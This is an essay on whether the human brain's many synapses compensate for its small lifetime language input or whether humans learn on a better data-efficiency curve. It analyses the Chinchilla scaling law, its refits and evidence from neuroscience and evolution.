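# Does the human brain make up for little data with many synapses, or does it need less data to begin with?

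## The puzzle and the formula behind it

A large language model is an artificial neural network that learns to predict text. Its abilities depend on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Training changes them a little at a time to improve the predictions. The brain learns in a loosely similar way, by changing the strength of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. So people who compare the two often treat one synapse as the counterpart of one parameter.

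A human brain has far more synapses than any published model has parameters, yet models train on thousands to a million times more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, depending on the model and the estimate. One explanation is that the brain's many synapses make up for its small supply of data. If so, human learning need not be any better than learning in artificial networks. The rival explanation is that people learn more from each sentence, and would do so even with smaller brains.

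### The figures

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, collects the usual numbers in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million words between birth and adulthood. Language models process tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so 200 million words are roughly 270 million tokens.

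The companies with the strongest models rarely publish their sizes. Patel estimates that a current frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters and is trained on somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens. Developers who release their models openly give firmer numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. The Kimi Team's report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 1 trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. Kimi (2026) describes a later model from the same developer, Kimi K3, as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters.

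DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about a sixtieth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but it trained on about 120,000 times as much text as an adult has encountered. The contrast is clearest in the ratio of text to size, which is 20 tokens per parameter for the model and one token per 370,000 synapses for the adult. All of these counts can be disputed. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters on each token, so one can argue about whether to compare that number or the total with the brain's synapse count. But no plausible correction would make the two ratios similar.

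Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the same mismatch in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He said that models were "maybe two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the human brain" but were "trained on three to four more orders of magnitude of data". (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.) He called this one of the remaining mysteries. He mentioned a theory that images supply most of what the brain takes in, but did not claim that it solved the problem. He thought the discrepancy would matter little in practice if larger models kept improving. Since then, the gap in size has narrowed to a factor of perhaps 20 to 60, while the gap in text has widened.

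### The Chinchilla formula

Stating the two explanations exactly requires a formula that connects size, data and performance. Performance is measured by the loss, and lower is better. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average, over many such points, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.135 for the correct token.

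Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, produced the best-known formula for it. Working at DeepMind, they trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They recorded where the loss of each one ended up and fitted a single expression to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

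Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, with fitted values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Researchers call this kind of fitted formula a scaling law.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. After "she poured herself a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, and no amount of training removes that uncertainty. The size term, A/N^α, is the loss added by having only N parameters, because even a perfectly trained network of that size falls short of a perfect predictor. The data term, B/D^β, is the loss added by training on only D tokens. These two terms make up the reducible loss, which more parameters or more text can remove.

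Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the data term as reflecting the limited number of training steps that the network makes on a sample of text. In their experiments, no model went through the full body of text even once. So B and β describe the training method as much as the language. This matters for the brain because a learner that drew more from each sentence, or kept going back over what it had heard, could have quite different values.

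Both penalties shrink slowly. Doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about a fifth, and doubling the text cuts the data term by slightly less. Halving the data term takes nearly twelve times as much text.

DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the constants above, its size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, so a shortage of text accounts for most of its reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues then used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a smaller model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term rises to 0.08, the data term falls to 0.16, and the total loss drops from 1.99 to 1.94. Although this drop is numerically small, Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test they tried. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

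Chinchilla was an attempt to train a compute-optimal model, which means dividing a fixed amount of computation between parameters and text to get the lowest loss. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D computation, so a bigger network has to be trained on less text. At the best split, moving a little computation from one side to the other doesn't lower the loss, and in the formula this happens where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways and concluded that parameters and text should grow in about equal proportion. One of their tables lists 20.2 billion tokens as optimal for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for a model with 1 trillion, which is where the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from.

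The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately train small models on far more data than it recommends, because small models are cheap to run afterwards. The rule is still useful for defining "over-parameterised" as having more parameters than it recommends for the amount of data. It recommends about 13 million parameters for 270 million tokens, and the brain has more than seven million times as many synapses.

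The constants are less secure than the rule. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a figure in the original article and fitted the same formula again. They found that the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the other two methods in the same article and also the way its authors trained Chinchilla. The fitting software had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed, and rounding had made the errors worse. The new fit does give about 20 tokens per parameter:

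L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

B is now five times larger than before, though the two fits use much the same runs, and its standard error is 1,293, more than half of the estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the least text for their size, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because the formula fit them poorly. Some large models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than others that used similar amounts of computation, and it is unclear why. The brain has about 0.000003 tokens per synapse, a far lower ratio than in any of these runs.

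### The two views in this notation

One can picture the formula as a landscape, with N along one side of the map, D along the other, and the loss as the height of the ground. Each choice of the five constants gives a different surface, which writers on the subject often call a "curve". A learner is the point on its surface given by its values of N and D.

The trade-off view holds that the brain's loss surface is no better than that of artificial networks, and that the brain sits at an extreme point on it, with N around 10^14 and D below 3 × 10^8. A learner can move along a line of equal loss on such a surface by giving up text and adding parameters, and on this view the brain has moved very far along one. The view allows the brain a worse size term, with a larger A or a smaller α, but not a better data term. A synapse might be noisier and cruder than a parameter, in which case the brain would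 need more synapses to do the same work.

The different-curve view holds that people have a better data term. Either B is smaller for people, so the penalty for limited text is lower throughout, or β is larger, so the penalty falls faster as text accumulates. In both cases, a person would need less text than an artificial network of the same size to reach the same loss, whether that size is small or large.

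Patel takes the different-curve view. He rejects the suggestion, based on counting each synapse as a parameter, that making models another ten or a hundred times larger might bring human-level data efficiency. His reason is that the formula limits how much text extra parameters can save. His Dwarkesh Podcast essay concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". On the trade-off view, the suggestion is reasonable, at least in principle.

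The two views are partly compatible, because a brain could have both a larger A and a smaller B. Such a brain would use synapses inefficiently and text efficiently. It would be over-parameterised, as in the trade-off view, and would also have the superior data term of the different-curve view. Showing that synapses are poor substitutes for parameters, or that the brain has far more synapses than its data would justify, therefore does not count against the different-curve view, because those findings concern N, A and α and the disagreement is over B and β.

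### One point, five unknowns

B and β are hard to estimate for humans because an adult provides only one value of N, one of D and, at best, one of L. That gives one equation with five unknown constants. If people and models were given the same text, E would be the same for both, but the other four would still be unknown.

Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that an adult with 100 trillion synapses and 270 million tokens of experience predicts text as well as Chinchilla does, with a loss of 1.94. With the other constants at their 2022 values, the formula gives this loss if B is 55 instead of 411. It also gives this loss if B stays at 411 and β rises from 0.28 to 0.384. That value of β is not implausible, since the best rate that Hoffmann and colleagues cite from theory, for training methods like theirs, is one half. A third possibility is that A is ten times larger, which would make synapses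 much less effective than parameters, and B is about 40.

These two learners have the same loss only at the amount of text considered here. After a hundredth as much text, the one with the smaller B would have a loss of about 2.6 and the one with the larger β about 3.1.

A defender of the trade-off view can also reject the supposition about an adult's loss. People do not report probabilities for the next token, so nobody can measure their loss directly, and the loss may not measure what people are good at. If an adult's loss is actually much higher than Chinchilla's, the formula can fit the human case with its 2022 constants unchanged and no special data term.

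Measuring more adults would not help much to separate the constants, since their brains have broadly similar numbers of synapses and most of them have encountered broadly similar amounts of language. The data points would all have similar values of N and D. Separating the constants requires varying N and D independently over a wide range, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with their models.

Even then, a collection of training runs may not determine the formula's five constants precisely. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) gives an artificial example in which two sets of constants both have a fitting error within 1% of the best possible. When the two fits are extended to 300 times the computation of the largest run, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differ by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei also took four collections of real runs from the literature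 and searched each for constants that fit the data at least as well as the standard method's answer. The resulting forecasts differed by factors of between 14 and 146. Imperfect fitting software causes some of that spread, but the artificial example shows that better software would not remove all of it.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on the original runs by fitting it to those that used less computation and predicting the results of those that used more. The errors grew as the gap in computation widened. A human brain is far outside the range of the 2022 fit. With 100 trillion synapses, it is about 6,000 times larger than the largest network in that fit, and it has encountered about a twentieth as much text as the least-trained one.

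## The case that the brain spends synapses to save data

The trade-off view starts from the Chinchilla formula, in which larger networks learn more from each example. With the 2022 constants, a network with 1 billion parameters needs about 1.6 trillion tokens to reach a loss of 2.2. A network with 10 billion parameters needs 93 billion tokens, because its size term is smaller and so its data term can be larger. A network with 100 billion parameters needs 42 billion. The saving shrinks at each step and eventually runs out, which is the basis of Patel's objection, but the first tenfold increase in size cuts the data needed by a factor of more than 17.

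Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this to the brain. Knoche estimates that the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, which would make it fifteen times the size of Claude Mythos, a large Anthropic model that rumour puts at 10 trillion parameters. He points out that AI developers have limited computation, which they can use for either more parameters or more text. An animal can't collect more than a lifetime of data, but its descendants can grow more synapses if they can get enough food to support them. Over many generations, he argues, this should produce a learner with many synapses and little data, or "enormous N, tiny D".

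Knoche thinks size is only part of the explanation, along with what people already know when they begin a task, what evolution supplies, and the brain's apparent ability to learn from imagined events. But he thinks size matters a great deal when comparing human drivers with self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software. The computer in a Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, which is less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in the brain. Knoche thinks these companies need so many miles partly because the network that steers has to fit on a computer inside the car.

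The example doesn't isolate the effect of size, since the teenager has already spent about seventeen years looking at the world and moving around in it, as Knoche himself notes. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, replied to the essay that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Knoche answered that there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a program that plans using a learned model of its surroundings, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. Until somebody builds it, the driving example illustrates the trade-off view but isn't evidence for it.

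Byrnes thinks the broader story, that the brain resembles a language model with 100 trillion parameters, is coherent but wrong. He rejects it partly because people keep learning throughout their lives and partly because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model.

### What synapses and childhood cost

Doubling a model's parameters takes a developer the same amount of computation as doubling its training text. For an animal, doubling the data would mean a childhood twice as long, with many more chances to die before it reproduces. A brain twice as large needs more food, which is a serious disadvantage but plausibly a smaller one. If so, selection would favour extra synapses well past the point at which a developer would stop adding parameters.

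The neuroscientist Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *In the Light of Evolution*, reviews cell counts from more than 30 species of mammal. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times larger, because the neurons themselves are bigger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only ten or eleven times larger. The human brain, with 86 billion neurons, follows the primate pattern, and she argues that it uses a lot of energy simply because it has so many neurons. This supports one premise of the argument, that our ancestors could add neurons while the tissue and energy needed for each one stayed fairly constant. The counts don't show that the extra neurons reduced how much experience people needed.

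The Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate how much greater the burden of extra data would have to be than that of extra synapses. At the best split for any learner, the benefits of 1% more synapses and 1% more data are proportional to the burdens they impose. With the formula's 2022 constants, a brain with 100 trillion synapses and 270 million tokens of data has a size term of 0.007 and a data term of 1.79. Adding 1% more data would lower the loss by about 0.005, while adding 1% more synapses would lower it by about 0.00002. Evolution would therefore have arrived at this split only if gathering 1% more data reduced the number of surviving offspring by about 200 times as much as growing 1% more synapses. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the figure is closer to 280.

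That is a steep ratio. One percent of an 18-year childhood is about two months. If the brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, as is usually estimated, 1% more brain takes about 0.2% more food. It's hard to believe that the two months would hurt an animal's prospects hundreds of times more than the extra food. The calculation also treats predicting text as the brain's only job, though many synapses serve sight, movement and other functions, so the exact number is unreliable. But it does suggest that the expected difference between the burden of gathering more data and that of maintaining more synapses would explain only part of the brain's high ratio of synapses to data.

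A defender of the evolutionary argument can greatly reduce the required ratio by supposing that synapses are poor substitutes for parameters. If A, the coefficient of the size term, is ten times larger for brains than for artificial networks, the ratio falls from about 200 to about 20. If A is a hundred times larger, the ratio falls to about 2. The argument is therefore much stronger if the brain's size term is worse than that of artificial networks, because an animal with crude synapses has good reason to grow many of them.

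Some people go further and conclude from the Chinchilla rule that the human brain is too large for the data a lifetime supplies. As further evidence that more neurons would not have helped, they point out that elephants and whales have neuron and synapse counts of roughly the same order as ours, though their bodies could carry much bigger heads. But the rule describes one kind of network, trained in one way on text, and there is no general reason to expect it to hold for a different architecture that learns differently from sight, sound and touch. Applying it also requires converting synapses to parameters and years to tokens, and either conversion could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Extra neurons could also be useful even if the rule holds, because it implies only that a learner with this much computation would do better to use more of it on data, which an animal with a fixed lifespan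 can't do.

These objections don't refute the weaker claim that selection favoured synapses over a longer childhood, because that claim requires only that extra synapses were less of a burden and that size brought some benefit. It doesn't settle how good the brain's learning procedure is. Knoche describes that procedure as tuned for a learner with many synapses and few examples. If such tuning lets a brain learn more from each sentence than a language model of equal size, then B is smaller for brains, and this part of his account belongs to the different-curve view.

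### Hinton's two remarks

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, has made both halves of the trade-off argument, about nine years apart. He made the first in November 2014, when he answered questions from the public on Reddit. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) reported on the session the following month. According to *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), a blog's copy of his answers, he said that the brain has about 10^14 synapses and that people live for only about 10^9 seconds. Those figures give about 100,000 synapses for each second of life. "So we have a lot more parameters than data," he concluded.

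In a later conversation published by AIhub, he made a similar calculation, supposing that each fixation of the eyes counts as one training example. A person makes perhaps 10 billion fixations in a lifetime, which leaves at least 10,000 synapses for each. Hinton applied the same ratio to MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and arrived at a network of about half a billion parameters. He said that such a network works. It soon makes no errors on the training images and then stops learning.

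Hinton's network succeeds on new examples, which answers an old worry that a learner with thousands of adjustable connections per example might memorise its examples and fail on anything new. In O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, Hinton also mentions a theory that the brain's neurons send noisy, all-or-nothing signals because noise discourages memorising, much as dropout does in artificial networks. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which allows a network to be much larger than its data would otherwise permit. He says nobody knows whether neurons fire in spikes for this reason. The digit network still trained on the full collection, so its success shows that a learner can generalise despite surplus connections but doesn't show that the surplus reduces the number of examples it needs.

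In 2020, Hinton thought that AI would need a massive increase in scale. In an interview excerpted by Slashdot, he noted that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was about a thousand times smaller than the brain. By 2023 he had drawn a different conclusion from this difference in size. Fortune (2023) reported his view that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, yet GPT-4 had "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any one person. He suggested that it might have a much better learning algorithm than the brain, and told Scott Pelley, in an exchange reproduced by Digital Scholarship, that chatbots seemed to have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

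The algorithm Hinton had in mind is backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial networks. It works backwards from an error at the output, calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected that error, and gives each parameter its own precise correction. Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain can do quite the same thing, since it would need to send detailed error signals back along its connections. Hinton had spent much of his career hoping that making networks more like the brain would improve them, but Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that he had stopped believing this.

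His second remark suggests that the brain gets less out of each parameter than a model does. If a model holds hundreds of times more knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, each of its connections holds tens of thousands of times more than a synapse does. In the formula, that means a worse size term for the brain, which the evolutionary argument depends on.

But GPT-4 had also read vastly more than any person. Someone who has encountered 200 million words can't know the contents of a library, however good their synapses are. Hinton's first remark makes the second harder to interpret, because a brain with far more synapses than data would hold little knowledge per synapse even if each synapse could store a great deal. An artificial network with 100 trillion parameters, trained on 270 million tokens, would also hold little knowledge per parameter. The comparison is therefore consistent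 with synapses being worse than parameters, but also with synapses being equally good and mostly unused.

"Better learning algorithm" can also mean either one that packs more knowledge into each connection or one that learns from fewer examples. Hinton's evidence concerns the first. An algorithm could be excellent at that and still need thousands of examples where a person needs one.

### Two theories of how size affects learning

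In a 2019 article in PNAS, Raman, Rotondo and O'Leary analysed mathematical models of neural circuits of different sizes, all learning the same task. They found that adding more synapses than the task requires can make learning faster and more accurate. The analysis doesn't depend on a particular learning rule, so it applies even if the brain doesn't use backpropagation.

A much simplified case shows why. Suppose a circuit's output is the sum of the contributions of N synapses and has to rise by one unit. Each synapse must then change by 1/N. Doubling the number of synapses halves the change each must make, so if a synapse can change only a little at a time, the larger circuit finishes sooner.

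Real synapses also fluctuate at random. If N synapses each drift independently by an amount s, they add an error of s√N to the output. Doubling the number of synapses increases this error by about 41%, and learning can't remove it because new noise keeps arriving. Once a circuit is large enough to reach its target in the time available, further synapses mostly make it less accurate. Raman and his co-authors find that when synapses are noisy, there is a best circuit size for a given task, and extra connections beyond that size slow learning.

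This result supports the trade-off view more than anything else in this section does. It shows that a noisy biological circuit could learn faster with more synapses, which the Chinchilla formula can't show because it was fitted to noiseless artificial networks. It also implies that extra synapses stop helping beyond some limit, whereas in the formula another parameter always helps a little. The limit for the human brain depends on how noisy its synapses are and how hard its tasks are, and the theory provides neither number. We therefore can't tell from it whether the brain's size reduces the data it needs by 10% or by a factor of a thousand.

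In *From generative AI to the brain*, the physicist Gros (2025) describes a different limit, which is training time. When two fully trained artificial networks differ only in size, their relative performance is roughly proportional to their numbers of parameters, but the resources needed to train a network fully grow with the square of its size. Gros applies this to a human brain twice the normal size. If an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, the larger one would take four times as long, or 60 years. Because networks often improve little for most of their training and then quickly towards the end, he expects the larger brain to lag behind the ordinary one for the first 40 or 50 years, so it would have offered little evolutionary advantage.

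If Gros is right, extra synapses increase the experience a brain needs, and the trade-off view's first premise is false. But his estimate has two weaknesses. One is that the square law counts all the resources used in training, chips as well as time. In the compute-optimal case, a network of twice the size trains on twice as much text, and each token takes twice the computation. A brain of twice the size has twice as many synapses working at once, so it can do the extra computation per token without taking longer. Only the doubled text adds time, so training would take 30 years, not 60.

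The other weakness is that Gros assumes a brain has to complete its training on the schedule that is efficient for a computer. On the trade-off view, a brain never completes that schedule. In the Chinchilla formula, the larger of two networks has the lower loss after any given amount of text, so a person with a brain twice the size would be slightly ahead from the start. Gros assumes instead that improvement comes late, but he offers no evidence that this is true of brains. He also allows that the brain's energy needs may have set its size. His argument is best taken as a reminder that extra size might delay learning, and it doesn't support the trade-off view.

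### Brain size, brain damage and differences between people

If synapses save data, animals with more of them should learn more from the same experience. Comparisons between species give this only mixed support. Herculano-Houzel notes that elephant brains are two to three times as large as human brains, and those of some whales and dolphins four to six times as large. The few measurements available suggest that synapse density is about the same across species, so these animals should have several times as many synapses as people. Abilities also differ strikingly between species with brains of similar size, such as cows and chimpanzees (about 400 grams) or rhesus monkeys and capybaras (70 to 80 grams).

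This counts against the simplest version of the trade-off view, in which the number of synapses alone determines how much a brain can learn. A defender can reply that primate brains use their synapses better, perhaps because they have more neurons for their size. That is reasonable, but it attributes the difference to how the brain is built rather than to how many synapses it has. If a better arrangement can make one mammal learn more than another with the same number of synapses, it might also make a person learn more than an artificial network.

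Studies that combine brain scans with intelligence tests in humans find a modest positive correlation between brain volume and test scores, usually between 0.2 and 0.3. Volume therefore accounts for roughly 4 to 9% of the variation in scores. The direction of the correlation fits the trade-off view, but its size fits less well, because a learner with a large surplus of synapses should gain almost nothing from a few more. On the 2022 surface, a brain with 10% more synapses than average would have a loss only 0.0002 lower, while 10% more text would lower it by nearly 0.05. The correlation could also arise without any direct effect of size, for instance if good health or nutrition in childhood improves both brain growth and test scores. The different-curve view is also compatible with larger brains learning better, so the finding doesn't favour either view.

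Brain damage is a test in the opposite direction. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to walk and talk, though often with lasting difficulties. Hinton said in his Reddit answers that the cortex is much the same all over, and that when a child loses part of it early, other parts can take over its functions. He took this as a sign that the brain has a general-purpose learning procedure.

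This is also what we would expect if the brain is over-parameterised. Removing half of 100 trillion synapses raises the size term in the 2022 formula from 0.007 to 0.009. A child could make up for that with about 0.4% more language, which is less than a month's worth in an 18-year childhood. Even if A is ten times larger for brains, about 4% more would be enough. Actual recoveries are less complete than the formula predicts, but the children were seriously ill before the operation, and surgery removes particular structures as well as synapses. Disease may also have left the lost hemisphere contributing little for years.

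So early recovery fits the claim that the brain has synapses to spare, but it isn't evidence that the spare synapses save data. If a child with half a brain can learn a language from roughly the usual amount of speech, the other half can't reduce the amount needed by very much. A better learning procedure would explain the child's success equally well.

Differences in ability between individuals are harder to explain if human brains follow a power law, a curve on which each further improvement takes a constant multiple of the resources. Some people make scientific discoveries while others struggle with simple written problems, and people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Yet healthy adult brains differ in size by less than a factor of two, and on the 2022 surface even a full doubling would lower the loss by only about 0.0015, out of a total near 3.5. Most people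 also have broadly similar amounts of experience, so we would expect them to be almost equally capable.

There are several ways to reconcile the two. Small differences in loss might correspond to large differences in what a person can do, if many tasks become possible within a narrow range of loss. The differences between people might also be smaller than they seem, because intelligence tests focus on problems that only some people can solve and leave out the enormous number that everyone finds easy. In either case, the brain could have the same constants as an artificial network.

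The other explanations involve something besides N and D. Many slightly harmful mutations might make neural signals noisier. That would particularly damage long chains of reasoning, where one error spoils everything after it, and it would fit the finding that people with higher scores also tend to react faster. Or the fine wiring of the brain might differ from person to person in ways that change the constants, so that two people with the same number of synapses and the same experience would have different losses. Nobody has identified such differences. But if small genetic changes can give one person better constants than another, the much larger differences between a brain and a language model could have the same effect.

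## The case that humans learn on a different curve

In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel uses a short piece of algebra to argue against the trade-off view. He calculates that even giving a model infinitely many parameters would cut the text it needs to reach the same loss by a factor of only about ten. He estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data than current models, so extra size can't close the gap.

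The algebra is correct, but its relevance to brains depends on whether the Chinchilla formula still holds for a learner with so many parameters and so little text, and on whether human ability shows up as low loss at all.

### What infinite parameters would save

At the compute-optimal split, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the size term equals β/α times the data term. The reducible loss, which is the sum of the two, is therefore 1 + β/α times the data term. In a network with infinitely many parameters the size term is zero, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss is back where it started. Since the data term is B/D^β, the text can then shrink by a factor of

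(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the 2022 constants, 1 + β/α is 1.82 and 1/β is 3.57. Raising the first to the power of the second gives an 8.5-fold saving in data, so Patel's "about ten" is a fair rounding.

The saving is small because size accounts for only about 45% of the reducible loss at the compute-optimal split. It is larger for a model trained on far more text than that split calls for, since a larger share of its loss comes from being small. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.175 and the data term is 0.084, so an infinitely large network could reach the same loss with 55 times less text. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens, the saving is only 3.5-fold, or 22-fold counting only the 49 billion parameters the model uses on each token.

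These figures depend on the constants, which are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered a more precise value of β, 0.2849, from comments in the source file of the original article. Rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. They also repeated their own fit after adding back the five runs they had left out, which had the least text for their model size. This gives a much larger B, 12,530, but its standard error is 61,650, so this fit deserves little weight. The table applies the same calculation to all four sets of constants. Its last column shows how much text an infinitely large network would still need to match the model with 8 billion parameters.

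| Constants | Saving from the compute-optimal split | Saving for 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens | Text still needed, as a multiple of an adult's 270 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 8.5 | 55 | 1,000 |
| 2022, unrounded | 8.5 | 78 | 700 |
| 2024 refit | 7.1 | 166 | 330 |
| 2024 refit, with the five runs restored | 6.4 | 330 | 170 |

So "about ten" is too low for the small, heavily trained models that many people use. But even in the most favorable row, an infinitely large network would still need 170 times as much text as an adult has encountered.

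Patel adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result. That is true of these fits, since moving β in the 2024 refit by two standard errors either way keeps the compute-optimal saving between 6.7 and 7.6. It is less true in general, because β appears in the exponent. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Xu, Elmatad and colleagues, 2026) compares published loss surfaces on which β/α ranges from about 0.97 for Llama 3, Meta's text model, through 1.56 for a model of audio and text, to 1.91 for one that combines several media. With β held at 0.28, those ratios would give savings of 11, 29 and 45.

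A much smaller β would matter more. If both exponents were 0.1, infinite parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000, which is within Patel's range for the human advantage. Some older scaling laws do have exponents near 0.1, partly because they leave out the floor E, which makes a curve that levels off look shallower. But a brain is finite, and with exponents this small the size term shrinks very slowly as parameters are added. Starting from the compute-optimal split, a hundred times more parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of only 23.

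### The brain in the formula

On the 2022 surface, a brain with 100 trillion synapses is so large that it might as well be infinite. With 270 million tokens of experience, its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.007 + 1.79 = 3.49

A loss of 3.49 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for the correct token, compared with 14% for Chinchilla. A compute-optimal network would reach the same loss with about 87 million parameters and 2.3 billion tokens. The brain in this calculation has a million times as many parameters as that network, which lets it reach the same loss with about an eighth of the text. Patel treats his 200 million words as 200 million tokens, which raises the loss slightly, to 3.64. A compute-optimal network would match that with 68 million parameters and 1.7 billion tokens.

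Such a network would be about as small as the smallest ones in the Chinchilla experiments, and its writing would be clearly worse than an educated adult's. The other constants in the table don't help much, since they put the adult's loss at 3.33, 3.54 and 3.83.

Assuming that synapses are better or worse than parameters barely changes the result. If A were zero, so that the brain's finite size added nothing to its loss, the loss would be 3.48. If A were ten times larger, the loss would be 3.55. To match Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, even an infinitely large network would need about 320 billion tokens, roughly 1,200 times what an adult has encountered.

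If the brain follows the same formula as the Chinchilla models, an adult should predict text about as badly as a very small language model. A defender of the trade-off view can accept that prediction and say that people are good at things other than predicting text, or deny that the formula applies to a learner so far outside the range of the experiments. But they can't use the formula to show that larger models need less data and then assume that the savings continue until they reach the human level.

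### What a better curve would look like

On the different-curve view, a person's data term is smaller than 1.79. Suppose a person reaches a data term of about 0.068 with 270 million tokens, the same value DeepSeek-V4-Pro reaches with 32 trillion. The person would then be about 120,000 times more data-efficient.

One way to get this saving is with a B that is 26 times smaller, about 16 instead of 411. That would cut the text needed by a factor of 120,000 because the formula raises the amount of text to a small power. The saving would be the same at every level of skill. A child who had reached the data term that a network reaches after a billion tokens would have needed 120,000 times less text than the network, just like the adult.

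The other possibility is that humans have a larger exponent, β. If B stayed at 411, β would have to rise from 0.28 to 0.45, and the human advantage would then grow with experience. It would be only about 2,400-fold at the data term a network reaches after a billion tokens. Comparing people and models at several stages of learning could therefore, in principle, distinguish the two kinds of advantage.

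Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) give an estimate of this second kind in *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws*. They assume that current models, trained on about a trillion tokens, already use language as well as people do, and that a ten-year-old has learned from about 100 million. The gap is a factor of 10,000. In a scaling law with no floor and an exponent of 0.10, raising the exponent to 0.15 would close the gap, because a trillion to the power 0.10 and 100 million to the power 0.15 are both about 16.

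The estimate shows how sensitive the data requirement is to the exponent, but not that the exponent is easy to raise from 0.10 to 0.15, which is a 50% increase. The estimate also assumes that the constant in front stays the same, but the constant and the exponent are hard to separate in practice. The unrounded 2022 fit and the 2024 refit describe many of the same training runs, yet their exponents differ by 0.08, and the refit's larger constant B largely offsets its larger exponent β. A claim about a learner's exponent therefore means little without a value for the constant.

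People could also have a lower loss because their floor, E, is lower. In theory E depends only on the text, so it should be the same for every learner, but people often have information that the text leaves out. Someone who can see the table knows whether the cup contains tea or coffee. But a lower E can't explain much of people's advantage. For our adult to match Chinchilla's loss with the 2022 data term unchanged, E would have to fall from 1.69 to about 0.14, which would make language almost perfectly predictable to anyone who was present.

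### Does the exponent belong to the data or to the learner?

If the statistics of language fix the exponent β, then a brain and a language model that learn the same language have the same β, and any human advantage in the data term has to come from the coefficient B. If β depends on how a system learns, the brain could have evolved a way of learning that gives it a larger β.

A leading hypothesis, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), is that scaling laws reflect the structure of natural data, which may itself follow power laws. One group of theories treats learning as approximating a smooth function on a surface. More examples allow a finer approximation, but the error falls more slowly when the surface has more dimensions. In another group of theories, a task consists of many separate skills, some useful far more often than others.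 A network learns the most often useful skills first, so each further skill removes less error.

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derives both pictures from a single model, borrowed from the physics of how clusters form in random networks. Data points that call for the same behaviour form clusters. Learning looks like acquiring separate skills when there are many clusters of very different sizes, and like approximating a surface when one giant cluster dominates. The learner still matters in the surface case, because the exponent is c/D, where D is the number of dimensions of the surface (not the number of tokens) and c depends on how the learner approximates the function. c is at least 2 for a learner that uses flat pieces and at least 4 for one that uses sloping pieces, so a better approximation method can double the exponent on the same data.

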